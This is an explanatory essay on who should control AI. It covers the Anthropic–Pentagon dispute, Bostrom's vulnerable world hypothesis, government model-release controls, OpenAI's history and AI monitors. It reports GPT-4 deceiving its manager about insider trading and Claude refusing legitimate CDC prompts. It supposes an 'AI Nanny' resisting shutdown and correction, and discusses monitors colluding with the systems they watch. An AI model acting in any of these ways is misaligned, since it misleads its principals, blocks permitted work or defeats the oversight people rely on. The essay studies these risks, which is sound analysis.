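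Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 traded shares for a simulated company whose management disapproved of insider trading. When GPT-4 received an illegal tip about a merger, it usually traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. GPT-4 is an old model, and nobody had ordered it to break the law, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would respond to an illegal order from a president.

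Models also refuse requests they shouldn't. In 2025 Claude rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It is harder to test whether a model would refuse to help with a coup, since the model may recognise the test.

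### Anthropic and the Department of War

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, used special versions named Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the Department to use them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could identify a target and attack it without a person deciding. The Department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

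That autumn, the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic was also concerned that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that legislators had not foreseen, so a programme could be lawful and still do what the law was meant to prevent.

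In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security, to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

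Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The military had six months to phase out Claude and was reportedly still using it in the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

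An earlier military operation had added to the mistrust. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), officials complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about its use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and before the designation Amodei told the Department that he did not object to how it had used Claude.

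### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk under the law in question | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product |
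| Why the Department acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice to Anthropic | Violated its right to due process | Lawful, and any error under the statute was harmless |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Let the designation stand |

Lin relied on what the officials had said and done. Their posts called the company arrogant and attacked its "ideology". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, the government was discussing with Anthropic how agencies could use its new model, Mythos. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

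She also looked at what Anthropic could do to a military system. Once the Department has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic can't see how the military uses it, change it or switch it off. The two limits exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. The Department and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it.

The D.C. Circuit's majority saw a danger even without a remote switch, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the military can't keep using old versions forever. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges agreed that Anthropic's advocacy for AI regulation was protected speech, but did not think it had caused the exclusion.

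The majority is right that a developer can change a model's behaviour between versions, and that this matters more than a kill switch. But every AI developer can do the same, and Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic differed in openly refusing to accept "all lawful uses". A company that accepted that term and quietly trained its own limits into the model would be more dangerous, but a rule that singles out open refusal wouldn't apply to it.

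Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read "manipulate" as covering hostile and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, an industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, fears in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

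The two rulings conflict less on the statutes than they seem to. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the law she applied. The rulings do conflict on why the government acted and on whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. An AI that followed the law would have had trouble with this case, since federal judges looking at the same events reached opposite conclusions within a month.

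On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also complained that it had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations receive.

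The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, and appeals in the two cases could take years.

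### An elected government or a private supplier

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that in a republic the President and the Secretary must balance the risks. If Anthropic can decide that the military shouldn't use AI for one lawful purpose, another supplier could decide that it shouldn't use AI to defend an ally. A supplier's executives might have good judgment, but they could sell the company, change their minds or come under pressure from investors.

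A limit could also cause trouble in the middle of an operation. A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, testified that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to the two limits if the Department called them in real time. Commanders would reasonably object to waiting for a company's approval during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but the company would still decide when to grant an exception.

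The government also has no easy way to check what a supplier has put into a model. Its lawyers told Lin that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the Department to evaluate like physical hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. A buyer that can't inspect a product has to trust the seller, which is a good reason for caution about Anthropic and equally about its rivals.

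Anthropic's best argument starts from the fact that it built Claude and knows how Claude fails. An aircraft manufacturer can warn an air force not to fly its planes in a storm without taking command of the air force. Anthropic's limits were few and public, and it told the Department about them before the Department signed. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic claimed a veto only over how the military used Claude.

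The surveillance limit is harder to defend as a safety warning, because part of the worry is that Claude would be too good at surveillance, so the company argues from democracy instead. If AI replaces the many people once needed to spy on a whole population, the supplier may be one of the last parties outside the government able to refuse. An administration that wants to watch its political opponents is the least likely to accept limits on surveillance, so its election victory doesn't settle whether the company should lift them.

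A company's legal right to refuse is less clear. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's refusal was principled, even noble, but was not speech, so the constitutional protection for speech might not cover it. The essay adds that an AI model may differ from most products because it is partly built out of expression, including Claude's constitution. Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026) notes that she left open whether the company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

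Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the government's right to choose its suppliers from a right to punish those who refuse. Lin accepted that the Department could buy its AI from anyone it liked. Thayer, who supported the government in court, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The government's arguments about elections and emergencies are strong reasons for the military to stop using Claude if it can't accept Anthropic's terms, but much weaker reasons for telling every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic, even on non-defence work, as Hegseth did in February.

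A government free to blacklist companies for setting open limits would also be left with suppliers that have no limits or hide them. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Amodei reportedly told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival. A government that bought from several suppliers would have less reason to fear or punish any one company's refusal.

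"All lawful uses" is very different from law-following AI, although the two sound alike. Under the Department's clause, officials decide what is lawful and the AI does as they ask. O'Keefe and his colleagues want the AI itself to refuse illegal orders, including orders from those officials. The Department's clause would let the president who closes the polling stations use the AI to do it, as long as a government lawyer had approved the order.

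Congress could settle the two limits by passing a law on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. This would answer the government's complaint that nobody elected Amodei. It would also bind every supplier, instead of only the one that objected, and cover whatever the military builds for itself. But most of this work happens on classified systems, where Anthropic couldn't see how its own model was being used. Congress would need somebody who had access to those systems and was independent enough of the Secretary to find out whether the military was obeying the law.

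## When the authority that controls AI becomes the danger

Whoever checked the military's AI for Congress would already need a lot of power. An authority that had to restrain every AI company, or an AI that was trying to take over, would need far more. That authority might then be as hard to control as the companies or the AI it was meant to restrain. The best-known argument that some dangers could justify such an authority is mostly about technologies other than AI.

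### Why ordinary policing might not be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary version of nuclear weapons. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his version, anybody could build one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would make the same discovery, and nobody could confiscate all the glass in the world. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the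 punishment. That would be at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If the police stopped 99% of them, at least 80 would still get through, and the police would have to stop 99.99% to bring the expected number below one.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition, which is roughly how the world is now, has three features:

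- States can't watch people closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group that plans a serious crime.
- The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their security is at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Most care a lot about their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

A world can be vulnerable even if nobody wants destruction. If a country could wipe out its rival's nuclear weapons by attacking first, each side would have a reason to attack before the other did. Small harms by billions of people could also add up to a disaster, as they would if burning fuel warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. Or a technology might have a hidden danger that even careful people missed. AI could make the world vulnerable in more than one way. It might help individuals make weapons,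 and Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligence could force the leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing to somebody more reckless.

He considers four remedies and expects little from two of them. He thinks stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and enormously damaging, though he favours delaying the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would help only a little with weapons that are easy to make, because a handful of destructive people could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He guesses that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk from these weapons by only 5 or 10%.

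That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He thinks a general defence needs both, because police can't stop their own government from starting a war and a treaty can't stop somebody working in a garage. His example of such policing is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. At $140 a person each year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Global governance could mean an institution that inspects every country, but one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on the rest would also count.

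Bostrom treats the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says it gives one reason for more surveillance and global governance, and he does not judge whether that reason outweighs the ones against them, though critics often read him as recommending both. One reason against is that surveillance could protect despots from revolt. Another is that a world government could be taken over by a terrible ideology, and no other country would then be left to show people a better way of living.

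Waiting until a black ball appears might leave only days to respond, so Bostrom considers building the surveillance system early and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to use it. Requiring permission from several independent parties before the system could operate might reduce that risk. He also suggests that it might be sensible to begin with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories.

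### Three replies

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied in 2022 that a state able to prevent a catastrophe might not do so. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country has them, because they benefit a small and politically active group. A government with total surveillance could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and might even cause them if that helped it keep power. Tabarrok also doubts that surveillance is necessary. If an engineered virus cost $5 for each person it infected, a vaccine at $1 a dose might be enough to defeat it. He would rather let individuals steer technology, because competition limits what each of them can do and the variety of their choices hedges against any one person's mistakes.

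Some of his readers thought he had underestimated the problem. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere, so discovering both at the same time would not make anyone safe. One reader also thought the world might need unusual surveillance only during an unusually dangerous period. These are good replies to his optimism about technology, but they don't answer his point about farm subsidies, that we can't assume a controller will do its job just because it is able to.

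Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes Bostrom's idea seriously but also names its rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with today's limited policing. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two, and argues that a civilisation might not know which kind of world it lived in. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire. But if somebody learned enough chemistry to light one, the magnesium would burn hot enough to release oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire could spread across the planet.

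Nielsen wants to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society while making its science and markets favour safer technology. Markets supply too little safety because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. One remedy would be to tax AI companies for the harm their products do to others, much as a carbon tax charges polluters, though it is hard to price a disaster that hasn't happened. He also sketches "provably beneficial surveillance" as a possible solution, so he doesn't reject Bostrom's remedy outright.

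The investor Peter Thiel has made a religious objection in lectures and interviews, warning of the Antichrist, the tyrant of Christian prophecy. He thinks the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". Thiel agrees that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI are dangerous, but he is more afraid of the world government that people might accept as protection from them. He has cited Bostrom's paper as an example of the thinking that leads to such a government. He also believes that technology has progressed too slowly for decades, and that more regulation would slow it further.

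People don't have to share Thiel's theology to agree that frightened populations give governments emergency powers and sometimes never get them back. But his argument doesn't establish how likely that is, and people would also talk constantly about Armageddon if it were close. Thiel is an awkward spokesman for the objection as well, because he co-founded Palantir, which sells governments software for surveillance and for choosing military targets.

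### How safe a controller would have to be

Much of this disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that unrestrained AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. A controller would cut that to 2%, but has a 5% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. The chance of avoiding both disasters is 98% × 95%, or about 93%, so the total risk is about 7% and the controller is worth having. If its chance of becoming a tyranny were above about 8%, the total risk would exceed 10% and the controller would no longer be worth having.

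This assumes that the tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe. If it did half as much harm, we could accept a risk of tyranny up to about 16%. If it did twice as much, perhaps because it tormented people for centuries, the limit would be about 4%.

The calculation also assumes that the two risks are independent, but this assumption matters less. The total would be 5% if AI catastrophes happened only under controllers that had already turned tyrannical, and 7% if the two disasters never happened together.

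A bigger problem is that a controller's strength probably affects both risks. The powers that let it stop a determined AI company would also help it stop its own opponents.

| Controller | Chance of AI catastrophe | Chance of lasting tyranny | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Weak | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Strong | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Very strong | 0.5% | 12% | 12% |

With these figures the weak controller does best, even though it prevents fewer catastrophes than the strong one.

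The risk also grows the longer the controller exists. If the strong controller had a 1% chance of turning tyrannical each year, its total risk would pass the 8% limit in the ninth year and reach about 39% after 50 years. A controller that is worth having during a few dangerous years might be far too risky to keep afterward, and controllers that seek power won't want to disband.

On the other hand, the example unfairly assumes that there is no risk of tyranny without a controller. A company or a president could use unrestrained AI to seize power. If the chance of this were 4%, and a controller would prevent it, we could accept up to about a 12% chance of the controller itself becoming a tyranny.

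Whether a controller is worth creating depends most on how dangerous people think AI is. Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 50%. If a controller cut that risk by the same four fifths, to 10%, it would be worth having even with a 44% chance of tyranny. Given the same proportional cut, somebody who put the risk at 1% should reject any controller with more than about a 0.8% chance of tyranny. These two people could agree completely about governments and still disagree about whether to create a controller.

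### A regulator for a country or the world

A national AI regulator would need to know who was training powerful models, test those models, and stop companies from releasing or using dangerous ones. Courts could overrule the regulator, legislators could cut its budget, and journalists could expose it. In a democracy, voters could replace the government that appointed the regulator's leaders.

The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, points out that if companies need White House approval to sell a model, an administration can demand concessions in return. The demands might begin with reasonable safety measures and later extend to what models may say about politics. The Chinese government already has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may tell them.

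The companies might also gain control of the regulator. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a draft law that Anthropic circulated among members of Congress. He thought the draft was much weaker than an existing proposal and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. Anthropic may have sincerely believed in its draft, but a company that helps write the rules for its own industry has an interest in the result. Even rules written in good faith can concentrate power by accident. For example, if a regulator paused half of the leading companies, the other half would get further ahead.

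A world regulator would need to inspect data centres everywhere, including those in the United States and China, and to prevail over a government that refused. No existing body can do this. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but can't punish a country that cheats. It can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five powers can veto a response. In 1946 the United States proposed a much stronger nuclear authority that would own the most dangerous facilities, and no country would be able to veto punishments. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

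An agency that relies on its member states for money and soldiers is unlikely to enslave them, but it is also unlikely to stop a superpower. An agency strong enough to defeat a superpower would have no outside rival, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Members could keep some control by supplying its troops and requiring several countries to approve any use of force. These limits would work only if members didn't need the agency to protect them from one another.

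### How Washington came to control model releases

The United States gained something close to a national AI controller in the summer of 2026, although Congress passed no law to create one. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the order dealt mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, continuing a shift away from safety questions such as whether AI reflects human values.

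In the order, Trump called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would share their most advanced models with the government. He stated that nothing in the order authorised mandatory licensing. Just Security, a website on law and national security, argued that he could not have imposed licensing anyway without a law to support it, and that the courts would have stopped him if he had tried.

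Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls instead. It told Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It presumably had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign.

The government justified the export controls by saying that Anthropic had behaved recklessly. A senior official said that officials had raised concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5 and that the company's response had damaged their trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude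 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

A government that believes a model could help people attack hospitals or power stations has good reason to act quickly. But the same administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but called this system arbitrary and said the ban probably had more to do with the feud than with the model. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The administration had published no criteria, so outsiders had no good way to tell whether the ban was a safety measure or a punishment.

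On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it bad news. By 8 July, the administration had approved a broad launch. No law had required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only.

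The think tank grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects to letting any president use this power alone and in secret. It says officials could, for example, let the Republican National Committee use a new model early before an election and refuse the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank doesn't allege that either has happened. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, as long as the government discloses them, courts can review them, and Congress can overrule them.

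The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and refused to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public still didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether companies could share models with other governments. Some secrecy makes sense, because a company that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. But Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so developers would know whether the rules applied to them.

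Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarianism, has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. The lawsuit is a real check that nobody could use against a tyrant, but it is slow. The export controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and many companies would rather accept a government request than spend months in court while a competitor sells its model.

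The episode partly supports the premise that controllers can become dangerous. Officials gained a great deal of influence over an industry within weeks, using a law that Congress had passed for other purposes. But they gave the models back, and their critics are still free to sue them, publish articles and campaign for new laws.

### One national project

A government could also take control of AI by building it. It would merge the country's leading companies into one project, or let a single company continue under close supervision. The project would need most of the country's advanced chips, its best researchers and a ban on domestic competitors. Supporters hope this would end the race between American companies, protect models from theft and leave more time for safety tests.

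In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively opposed merging the Western AI projects into one. They were unsure how a merger would affect the AI race, because it would remove the competition between those projects but might lead China to speed up. They were also unsure how it would affect security, because a single project could get more help from the intelligence services but would be a more attractive target. They were much more confident that a merger would concentrate power, and they thought the government could get many of the security benefits by helping several companies protect themselves.

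Congress could oversee a single project through committees and inspectors, and allied countries could demand a share in running it. But no rival company in the country would have AI good enough to check the project's models for a secret loyalty. A merged project also puts the developer and the regulator on the same side, because officials who have spent billions of dollars on the project will be reluctant to admit its models are unsafe.

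The project could become dangerous through a president who gave its AI orders that no court heard about, or through someone inside the project, as in Forethought's story about Dr. Nathan Reeves. It could also become dangerous gradually, if its leaders kept finding good reasons to stay ahead of China for one more year and used their lead to decide more and more of what the government does.

### OpenAI and the fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

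Nielsen observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several very power-oriented people to start what are now the leading AI companies. OpenAI is the best-documented case. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI development, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In December 2015, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity and share its research.

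By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they would need far more money than donors would give, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted control of it, at least at first. In September Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", meaning rule by whoever controlled artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of the work people do. He shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, could create one, and concluded that they shouldn't build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

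Musk stopped funding the organisation and left its board in early 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he got his job back after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. The board's authority was the main safeguard the founders had left in place, and it failed when tested. Employees' leverage usually limits a leader's power, but here they used it to get their leader reinstated.

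In October 2025, OpenAI dropped the cap on returns and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Musk, who by then had a rival AI company, had sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. In May 2026, a California jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding, so the verdict did not settle whether the restructuring had broken the founders' promises.

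No single company dominates AI today, so OpenAI arguably achieved its founders' original aim. But it did so by becoming one of the most powerful companies in the industry and intensifying the race. The founders recognised early that one of them could become the danger. Their emails may have helped keep Musk from taking control, but they still didn't have an organisation that could raise billions of dollars and reliably restrain its own leader.

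### An AI that polices other AIs

People might be too slow to restrain an AI that thinks much faster than they do, so some researchers would give the job to another AI. In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an ambitious version that he called an "AI Nanny". It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems around the world and control of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies until people understood them better, and its designers would require it to give up control within a fixed period, such as 200 years.

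An AI like this wouldn't take bribes or want luxury, but like the robot that fetches coffee, it would have a reason to resist being switched off. It might even classify the engineers trying to correct it as a threat to its task. A fixed term would help only if the AI still obeyed the instruction to give up its power when the term ended, and by then nobody might be strong enough to make it. Its operators could also be a danger, because whoever decided which AI systems counted as dangerous could have it shut down their rivals' systems.

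A much more modest version already exists, in which developers use AI to monitor other AI systems and alert a person when something looks wrong. A monitor that can only raise an alarm needs very little power, but it must catch what matters and not share the faults of the system it watches. Suppose one monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding a second monitor whose mistakes are unrelated would cut the misses to 1%. If the second is a copy of the first, both will probably miss the same actions, and the figure will stay close to 10%. A monitor might also cooperate with the system it watches if the two have similar goals, which is most likely when they are copies of the same model.

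This version leaves people in charge, but they have to respond in time. The more often an AI does damage within seconds, the stronger the case for letting the monitor stop it without human approval. That would start to give the monitor the kind of power that made the AI Nanny dangerous. Developers can limit this power by letting the monitor pause a system but not delete it, change it or take over its work.

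### Powerful regulators that don't rule

Existing regulators are the best reason to think that a strong controller needn't become a tyrant. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes. Both agencies can cost a company billions of dollars, but neither has ever seemed likely to take over the country. The FAA's failure with the 737 MAX was that it had been too weak. It had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety work, and it grounded the aircraft later than regulators in many other countries did.

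These agencies have narrow powers. Each controls one industry, commands no army, and depends on Congress for its money and on courts to enforce its decisions. An AI regulator could have similar limits, but privileged access to the most capable AI could help someone win an election or put down a protest, which inspecting a reactor doesn't. A regulator that can test a model therefore shouldn't automatically be free to use it. Old safeguards can also weaken. Congress gave nuclear commissioners fixed terms to protect their independence, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one without giving a specific reason.

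Someone will control AI even if no authority is created to do it, so the realistic choice is often between a controller with legal limits and one without them. If there is no regulator, the executives of a few companies decide which models are safe enough to release, and they have billions of dollars at stake in the decision. If there is no law, a president can make the rules in private, as happened in 2026.

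Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to give the government legal authority to control AI. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the states would keep some power.

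| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, can block models, can limit how fast capabilities grow |

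The MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, and is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Its regulator could require companies to keep people involved in AI research, which might amount to a ban on fully automating it. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties.

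Outside testers would make it harder for either a company or the government to hide a bad result. Government evaluators would probably learn more than outside testers, but they would also give the executive branch a permanent presence inside the companies that build the country's most powerful technology. One legal analysis suggests exempting AI regulators from some of the usual procedural rules so they can keep up with the technology, but those rules also help protect companies from arbitrary decisions.

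The timing of the SAFE AI Act shows how hard this balance is to get right. The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The Secretary might therefore have to decide which models were too dangerous before the standards for judging them took effect.

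## Spreading power instead of centralising control

The proposals in Congress would all give one government department the power to block AI models. Some writers would rather see capable AI spread among many people and organisations, so that nobody can dominate everyone else, than create such a strong controller. They also want defences good enough that an attacker with AI can't do much damage.

### Defences that don't need a ruler

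Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that no single company runs. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as using them doesn't mean handing more power to a central authority. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive.

He imagines an outbreak in 2042. Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most buildings already filter their air, and hospitals will soon be able to make a vaccine from free instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak ends within two months.

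Filtered air and voluntary health advice could be enough to make an outbreak shrink. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves this to 1.5. If 60% of people follow the advice and each of them infects 60% fewer others, the average falls by another 36%, to 0.96. The outbreak then shrinks even though 40% of people ignore the advice, so the government doesn't need to force anybody to follow it.

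Buterin thinks that spreading AI without building defences would leave attackers with the advantage, until somebody offered to protect everyone and stayed in charge permanently. He also distrusts central control for the sake of safety, including the kind of surveillance Bostrom considered, because a central authority can be the source of the danger. For example, he says the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. He opposes slowing down technology in general because delay would do harm and whoever cheated would get ahead.

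Critics told Buterin that superintelligence might arrive before the defences did. He responded by suggesting that people be legally liable for harm done with AI, starting with users, because they decide how to use it. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster, so the companies that build AI or offer it as a service could be liable too. Owners of equipment that an AI hacked to cause a catastrophe could also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. But Buterin thinks that armies, which are hard to sue, are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

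If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Data centre chips could contain a component that stopped them unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so these bodies couldn't shut down one country's data centres and leave another's running.

This would prevent a controller from favouring its friends, as a regulator that approves models one at a time easily can. However, each of the three bodies could stop nearly all advanced AI by refusing to sign, and could demand a great deal in return for signing. A chip maker might also secretly leave the component out for a favoured customer.

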